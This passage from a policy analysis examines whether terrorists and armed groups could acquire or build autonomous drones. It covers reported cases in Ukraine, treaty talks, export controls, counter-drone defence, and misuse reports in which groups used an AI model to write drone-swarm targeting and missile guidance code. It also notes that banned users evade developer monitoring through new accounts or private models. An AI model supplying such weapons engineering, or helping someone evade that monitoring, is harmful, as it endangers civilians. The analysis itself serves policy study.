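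Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the claim comes only from Kokhanovskyy and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. He had a commercial reason to exaggerate, but also a reason to keep quiet, because Ukraine officially forbids using AI in the last stage of an attack on people. The journal calls the ten drones a swarm, but neither account describes them coordinating. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that drones work better with a person in control. Either that or the ban would explain why the test was not repeated.

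If the account is true, the software's task was easy. The Ukrainians sent the drones over a stretch of front line where they were willing to hit anything that looked like a soldier or a vehicle, so the software didn't have to tell friend from enemy.

More physical evidence exists for the second case. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that one of these drones had worked without an operator. Its account, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out point by point, came from Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators:

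- The drones carried cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six sent out no radio signals.
- Each contained a small commercial computer made by Nvidia.
- The computer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted. It held images of the terrain, and the experts said its code showed which kinds of target the drone would recognise and attack.

Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones that had failed to explode, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. All the experts worked for one side in the war. Still, a missing antenna is hard to dismiss, and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack.

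It is less clear how much of the targeting the drone did itself. Investigators believe that an operator set it to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that its software then selected an object there, such as a propane tank. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) adds in *AI Is Killing Autonomously* that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. If so, the three died because the drone crashed short of its target, and their deaths don't show that it could find and attack people.

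Ukraine says that since May 2026 Russia has been testing drones around Zaporizhzhia that choose their own targets. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea, with no deaths reported so far. A Swedish drone developed with NATO's backing also chose and struck a target in a demonstration, but Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. In all these cases, a person set the area and the software made a narrow choice within it, and a terrorist could use the same method by setting a stadium as the area.

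### No documented attack by an armed group

News coverage up to December 2026 contains no documented case of a terrorist group, insurgency or cartel attacking with a weapon that chose its own target. In September 2026, *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) reported experts' view that advanced technology was reviving the terrorist threat to Western societies.

An armed group could have used such a weapon without anyone noticing. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 on its own "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", and an autonomous drone may leave behind neither video nor an operator's log. However, the Zaporizhzhia case shows that specialists can identify how a drone was controlled by examining its wreckage. Armed groups also like to advertise new weapons, as Islamic State did with its bomb-dropping quadcopters. Specialists routinely collect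 and study fallen drones in Ukraine, but hardly anyone does in Mali or Michoacán, so an isolated experiment there could escape notice more easily than a campaign.

The answer also depends on what counts as choosing a target. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, without anyone approving the attack, and insurgents have laid mines for generations. Israel's Harpy, designed in the 1980s, homes in on radar signals. People fear a weapon that searches for its victims and identifies them visually, and no armed group is known to have used one.

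### What has become easy and what hasn't

A drone that chooses its own target has to fly itself, recognise objects on camera, and do the computing on board. Civilian industries have solved much of each problem for their own purposes. Hobbyists, universities and companies maintain free autopilot software that keeps an aircraft stable and flies it along a route. Researchers publish programs that find people and vehicles in images, and others use them to count traffic or survey wildlife. Small, light computers made for robots are fast enough to run such programs in flight. Those in the Russian drones cost only a few hundred dollars each. According to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but resellers do. An armed group could presumably buy them from similar resellers.

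*Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a 2024 study from the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts autonomous weapons into three classes. It rates the homemade class, which it calls a "minimum viable product", as the most likely to reach non-state actors, because the means of building a "minimally functioning" weapon are "widely available". It also says that these weapons are fragile and that a single one would hardly trouble a modern army, though large numbers could.

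The study's second class, "military off the shelf", covers finished products that governments or companies sell, such as the Kargu-2. These are spreading quickly to anyone with enough money, including non-state actors, and they do more damage than homemade weapons. The class also includes systems of little use to terrorists, such as air defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles. The third class is "boutique" weapons, which a few rich states develop for particular tasks, such as disabling part of an enemy's nuclear deterrent. According to the study, these are unlikely to spread further for now.

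"Widely available" and "minimally functioning" are modest standards, and a group that met them would still have a lot to do. Recognition is the most obvious difficulty. Kallenborn described image-recognition software in 2021 as "highly brittle", citing a study in which changing one pixel misled it. The software has improved since then, but a drone must still cope with smoke, shadow, bad angles and its own vibration. These problems matter more to a cartel that wants to kill one particular rival than to a group planning an indiscriminate attack, which requires much less accurate recognition.

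Testing is harder to avoid. Developers find out why a drone misses by flying it many times, which takes open space, spare aircraft and freedom from surveillance. Islamic State had workshops and territory, which a cell in a European city lacks, but as far as Rassler could find, it never used even pre-programmed drones. Explosives are a separate problem that better software doesn't solve. Some of the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, even though they had the support of an arms industry.

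A capable small team could therefore probably build a crude autonomous drone now. Building one that works reliably is much harder, and building a thousand is far beyond what any armed group has managed.

### AI models as weapons engineers

Since about 2025, people without a software team have been able to use an AI model instead. The best evidence that weapons makers do this comes from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. It describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic banned the accounts it found.

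Starting in mid-May 2026, a small Russian team used Claude to develop software for a swarm of FPV drones designed to select their own targets, including people, and detonate without anyone's approval. Anthropic judged that the developers were probably freelancers who did both civilian and military work, not a Russian state entity, and thought they had ties to a regional university. The team claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry and two state programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to the group had done only ordinary freelance work.

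The team tested its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that any drone flew with the software or used it in an attack. A working simulation is still far from a working swarm, because real cameras get dirty and real radios fail. But the case shows that a handful of people outside government could attempt a project that Kallenborn, in 2020, expected non-state actors to find especially hard.

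The other relevant case was a cell in northern Yemen, though Anthropic does not name an organisation behind it. The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance code, with several copies of the model working on different parts at once. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

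Homing guidance alone does not make any of these an autonomous weapon. The case matters because Chertoff had expected a lack of tacit knowledge to hold groups back, and Claude evidently supplied some of the engineering. But Anthropic says the people in its weapons-development cases already had access to the hardware and expertise in it. AI helped experienced builders work faster, and the report contains no example of a novice who started with nothing and ended up with a weapon.

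Anthropic can see only its own customers, and it chose which cases to publish, so the six cases don't measure how common this is. They may also understate what is possible. None of the weapons work involved the company's most capable models, and models are improving steadily on its new tests, which include engineering drones to hit a moving target. The Yemeni cell had also built simulation tools that run without Claude, and kept them after the ban.

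### Do armed groups want autonomy?

Sceptics doubt that armed groups would choose such weapons even if they could get them. A 2024 RUSI paper argues that a weapon spreads only if it has an "adoption advantage", something it does for its user that existing weapons do not. In its assessment, advanced conventional weapons often still had an advantage over the homemade and off-the-shelf classes.

For most terrorists, familiar weapons and human pilots have a large advantage over autonomous weapons. Guns, vehicles and ordinary bombs are familiar and they work. A drone pilot needs about a month's training, can recognise a target better than cheap software, and can change his mind during the flight. A group that wants to attack with several drones can use several pilots. *A Plague of Locusts?* (2022), by Kallenborn, Gary Ackerman and Philipp Bleek, treats multi-drone terrorism as a threat in its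 own right, and such attacks do not require autonomous drones. An untested weapon may also explode among its makers, or miss and alert the police.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Subrahmanian (2026) takes a similar view of AI in general. He writes that it "will not transform terrorism overnight" and expects it mainly to make propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning easier. That is a reasonable guess about most groups, but it is less informative about the few that already run drone workshops.

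Jamming is the usual reason given for expecting these groups to adopt autonomy, and it is already pushing Russia and Ukraine that way. The argument is strong for insurgents who fight armies but weak for an attack on a market or a concert, where there is usually no jammer. The Jalisco cartel's fibre-optic cables are a cheaper way around jammers, but a cable can snag and limits how far the drone can fly. Insurgencies and cartels therefore have the best military reason to adopt autonomy, and they mostly want to hit soldiers, police and rivals. A small cell planning a massacre has a different reason, a shortage of pilots it trusts, but no known plot has yet depended on solving that problem.

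Russia and Ukraine are also testing these systems against real targets, which such groups cannot do themselves. Whatever works will become a product that states can sell, give away or lose. Chertoff thought capture was one way military code could spread, and captured code may not need much deciphering. At Zaporizhzhia, the Russians sent a drone with an unencrypted computer into enemy territory, and Ukrainian experts read what was on it. A group that recovered such a drone would need skilled people to use it, but fewer than it would need to build one from scratch. State-backed groups would not need those people, since a sponsor could supply finished weapons and trainers, as Iran has done with simpler drones.

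The spread of AI engineering weakens the sceptics' case more gradually. It makes these weapons easier to attempt, so a group no longer has to be sure of an advantage before it starts, but it does much less to reduce the consequences of failure, because someone still has to launch the weapon to find out whether it works.

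## What controls exist or have been proposed, and could they work?

### A duty to consider terrorists

The CCW's 2019 Guiding Principles mention terrorists once. Under principle (f), a state that develops or acquires new autonomous weapons should consider their physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and "the risk of acquisition by terrorist groups and the risk of proliferation". The wording comes from a list that the GGE finished at the end of 2018. States added only one principle in 2019, on how people and machines interact.

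Principle (f) allows a government to consider the risk and then go ahead anyway. As worded, it applies only when a state develops or acquires a weapon, so it does not cover a later decision to give that weapon to an ally.

*Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), by Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons policy, objects that the same paragraph could apply to any weapon. It also calls the mention of terrorist groups a "retrograde step", because every party to a conflict can commit crimes of terror and the label brings politics into a legal text. Iran, for example, does not regard Hezbollah as a terrorist group, so it could claim that a rule about terrorist groups does not cover weapons it sends to Hezbollah. The Geneva Academy, a research centre for humanitarian law, has complained that the talks treat proliferation only as a matter of terrorism. That leaves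 out transfers to governments, such as Turkey's delivery of the Kargu-2 to Libya.

Article 36 also notes that the principles rely on humanitarian law and leave out human rights law. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, and a lone attacker would most likely strike a city at peace.

The subject got little attention in the talks. The chair's summary in GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) mentions non-state actors in part of one sentence, alongside the possibility of an arms race.

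### The treaty talks up to November 2026

From 2024 to 2026 the GGE worked on a text that could become a treaty. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), mentions neither terrorists nor proliferation, though parts of it would affect both. States would have to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The ban is narrow because an army could lawfully use most autonomous weapons somewhere, for instance against tanks in an empty desert, so transferring them would stay legal. States would also have to prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction, which could cover a group that builds its own weapons. Another clause, intended to maintain human control, calls for weapons that a user can deactivate or that disable themselves. These features would also make a captured weapon less useful.

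The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, then presented the report to the meeting that prepared the CCW's five-yearly review. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the report covers a definition, the application of humanitarian law, human control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and accountability. He did not mention keeping autonomous weapons from armed groups.

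The definition at least covers what such a group might build. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operating it. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch had told delegates that the test is what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for. A hobby drone with a bomb and recognition software would therefore meet the definition.

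The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) did raise proliferation in August, warning in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that armed groups might acquire weapons designed to attack people, and that criminals or terrorists might use them. The ICRC asked for a ban on all such weapons, which the draft did not include. Of the changes proposed that summer, this ban was the most relevant to terrorism, because a group planning a massacre would want a weapon designed to attack people.

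The report instead became weaker on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced out several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a summary of the same story by China's state news agency, adds that they removed a requirement that the weapons work predictably and reliably. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. At the September meeting, Austria similarly said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it did not name them.

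Tan also reports that in June the Trump administration ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The existing version, from 2023, has provisions like those dropped from the UN text. No new version had appeared by late September.

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the report. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to the Guardian story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Most of them came to support a plan, described in Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), to negotiate for fifteen days in each of the next two years and finish a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish the draft in 2027.

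Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep its weapons under human control. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the United States worked with Russia to weaken the mandate.

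According to Løvold, the majority gave ground over one night. The proposed "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the text still called for states to negotiate prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia reportedly objected to those words too, and they were gone by 3.30. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it will be binding. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that talks will continue until 2028.

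Creutz (2026) pointed out in May, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, that consensus lets a single great power block decisions. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Governments negotiated bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way, without several of the largest military powers.

### Would a treaty affect people who ignore it?

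Terrorists will not sign a treaty, and anyone planning a massacre already intends to break graver laws. Supporters of a treaty reply that it would restrain armies and arms companies, reducing the production of military weapons that could reach non-state groups.

The 1997 landmine ban did a lot to limit the transfer and diversion of mines, but very little to stop armed groups from building their own. More than 160 states joined, the legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. But insurgents kept laying mines they made themselves. *Landmine Monitor*, the yearly survey by campaigners for the ban, attributed more than half of recorded casualties in 2019 to improvised mines.

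The benefit also depends on which producers join. Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A ban on autonomous weapons without Russia would not have affected the drones that fell around Zaporizhzhia with readable computers inside. It could still keep such weapons out of dozens of smaller armies, some of which guard their stores badly. The best argument for not waiting until 2028 is that this is easier to do before those armies have bought the weapons.

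States can guard weapons stocks without a treaty. They have had some success with shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, which armed groups can steal but would struggle to build. In 2003 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, agreed on detailed rules for selling and storing these missiles, including regular counts. The United States has helped other countries destroy more than 30,000 of them. Such controls can fail when a state collapses, as in Libya in 2011, when looters emptied its stores. But similar rules for autonomous weapons would replace "consider" with requirements that an inspector could check.

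### UN resolutions, export controls and sanctions

UN Security Council Resolution 2370, adopted unanimously in August 2017, aims to keep weapons from terrorists and names drones and their components. It repeats a binding duty from 2001 to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists. In December 2023 the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee added the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles, which give governments non-binding advice on countering terrorists' use of drones. The committee's staff visit countries and recommend changes, but they cannot punish a government that ignores their recommendations.

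Neither document has visibly slowed the spread of armed drones. Dozens of armed groups carried out their first drone attacks in 2025, eight years after the resolution. United Nations members have not agreed on a definition of a terrorist, so the duty is clearest for groups on the UN sanctions lists, such as Islamic State, and weakest for the proxies that governments arm.

The Security Council's Resolution 1540 of 2004 is a stronger model. It requires every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors and to control the related materials. It covers drones only as a means of delivering those weapons. Classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, as Kallenborn proposes, would not by itself bring them under the resolution.

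Export controls mostly cover larger drones than armed groups use. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of 35 states, applies its strictest controls to drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and looser ones to other drones with that range. The Kargu-2 flies only a few kilometres, too short a range for either. The Houthis' long-range drones would be covered, but Iran is not a member. The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members control military drones and the more capable civilian ones, but each member decides on its own exports. Most hobby drones fall below the arrangement's thresholds.

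China, which makes most of the world's small drones, belongs to neither group. It has banned the export of civilian drones for military use since 2023, yet both armies in Ukraine still rely on Chinese drones and parts. Exporters can rarely tell where motors or small computers will end up. The computers in the Russian drones reached Russia through resellers.

Embargoes and sanctions have a mixed record against sponsors. The Security Council banned arms supplies to the Houthis in 2015, but within four years they had long-range drones. In July 2025 forces allied with Yemen's government seized about 750 tonnes of Iranian weapons on their way to the Houthis, including drone engines, according to the US military. The loss must have hurt the Houthis, but its size also suggests that a lot was getting through. Sanctions work even less well against buyers on the open market. Islamic State spread its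 orders over many shops, and a blacklist helps only after investigators have found the buyer.

### Controls on civilian products

Governments could regulate the commercial goods that armed groups might use to build weapons. Russell and Scharre, who disagreed about *Slaughterbots*, both signed a 2019 roadmap that suggested this. It proposed controls on large sales of robots that buyers could easily arm. It also proposed making civilian robots less dangerous through geofencing (software that keeps a drone out of chosen areas), built-in kill switches, and control systems in hardware that users cannot reprogram.

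Geofencing has been tried once in wartime, when DJI blocked its drones from flying over much of Iraq and Syria in 2017. Islamic State's drone campaign collapsed that year, but for several overlapping reasons, so how much the block contributed is unknown. In January 2025, DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States and replaced them with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

Hardware locks would face a bigger obstacle because many FPV drones are assembled from separate parts and run free software, so no manufacturer is in a position to lock them. To control these drones, governments would have to restrict motors, circuit boards and small computers that hobbyists, farmers and universities also use, and nobody has proposed a workable way to do that.

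The United States has required owners to register all but the lightest drones since 2015, and most drones must now broadcast an identity in flight. An attacker will not follow either rule, but the rules still help police at a stadium by letting them concentrate on any drone that isn't broadcasting an identity.

Sellers could do more to spot suspicious orders. Since 2021, EU law has required shops and online marketplaces to report suspicious purchases of chemicals that can be made into explosives. A similar rule for drones and their parts might have caught Sujan, who placed the same order twelve times in a day. It would catch a cell buying hundreds of motors more easily than one buying six, so it is better suited to preventing mass attacks. A patient buyer could still split the order among many shops. The existing rules on explosives also matter, because a home-built drone needs an explosive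 charge however advanced its software is.

### AI developers' safeguards

AI companies have become an unplanned check on people who build weapons. A company that runs its model on its own computers can read customers' requests, refuse to help and close accounts, as Anthropic did in the Russian and Yemeni cases. It may learn of a project long before any arms inspector could. This check is valuable against groups that build their own weapons, because treaties and export controls are weakest there.

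A banned customer can easily get around these controls by opening another account, switching to a less careful company, or downloading a model and running it privately, where no developer can see the questions. The Yemeni cell kept the simulation tools it had already made. Harmful requests are also hard to spot when they look innocent, because film-makers and rescue teams use the same kind of code to make a drone follow a person.

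Bans probably cost a weapons project some time and convenience. Nobody has shown that one ended a project.

### Counter-drone defence

Unlike the controls above, defence works the same way however the attacker got the drone. It also has the most evidence behind it. Jammers helped against Islamic State, and armies in Ukraine now stop a large share of some types of drone.

Much of that success depends on a radio link. Police commonly detect drones by the signals that pass between pilot and aircraft, and stop them by jamming those signals. Neither method works on drones like those at Zaporizhzhia. Defenders need radar, cameras or microphones to find such a drone, and something physical to stop it. Stopping it this way is harder over a crowd because the wreckage and any explosive fall on the people below.

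Governments have started to pay for protection against drones at home. Before the 2026 football World Cup, the United States gave its host states and the Washington area $250 million for counter-drone equipment, and Congress let trained state and local police bring down threatening drones, which previously only a few federal agencies could do. These measures suit events with a known place and date, such as a final or an inauguration, but they do little for everyday places such as markets, because no city could afford to protect them all.

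### The measures against each route

| Measure | Transfer by a sponsor | Diversion from an army | Self-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding Principle (f) | Doesn't cover giving weapons away | States need only consider the risk | No effect |
| Binding treaty (no negotiations agreed) | The landmine ban almost ended legal trade, but major powers stayed out | Fewer weapons to lose, if producers join | Weak: insurgents made their own mines |
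| Resolution 2370 and the Abu Dhabi principles | Binding duty not to arm terrorists, but no agreed definition of them | Mostly advice | More groups use drones each year |
| Missile Technology Control Regime and Wassenaar | Cover long-range drones, but Iran is outside both | Storage rules for anti-aircraft missiles offer a model | Miss most hobby drones and parts |
| Embargoes and sanctions | 750 tonnes seized in 2025, but Houthi drones kept improving | Little effect on theft or capture | Resellers and false names defeat them |
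| Guarding and destroying stocks | No effect | Over 30,000 anti-aircraft missiles destroyed, but Libya's stores leaked | No effect |
| Geofencing, registration and reports of odd orders | No effect on military weapons | No effect on military weapons | DJI's block coincided with Islamic State's decline; home-built drones escape it |
| AI developers' monitoring | Little effect, since sponsors have their own engineers | Could deny help with captured code; no known case | Anthropic banned weapons builders, but one cell kept its tools |
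| Counter-drone defence | Stops many drones with a radio link; costly against large numbers | Same, though a captured autonomous drone may need no link | Same, with little evidence from cities at peace |
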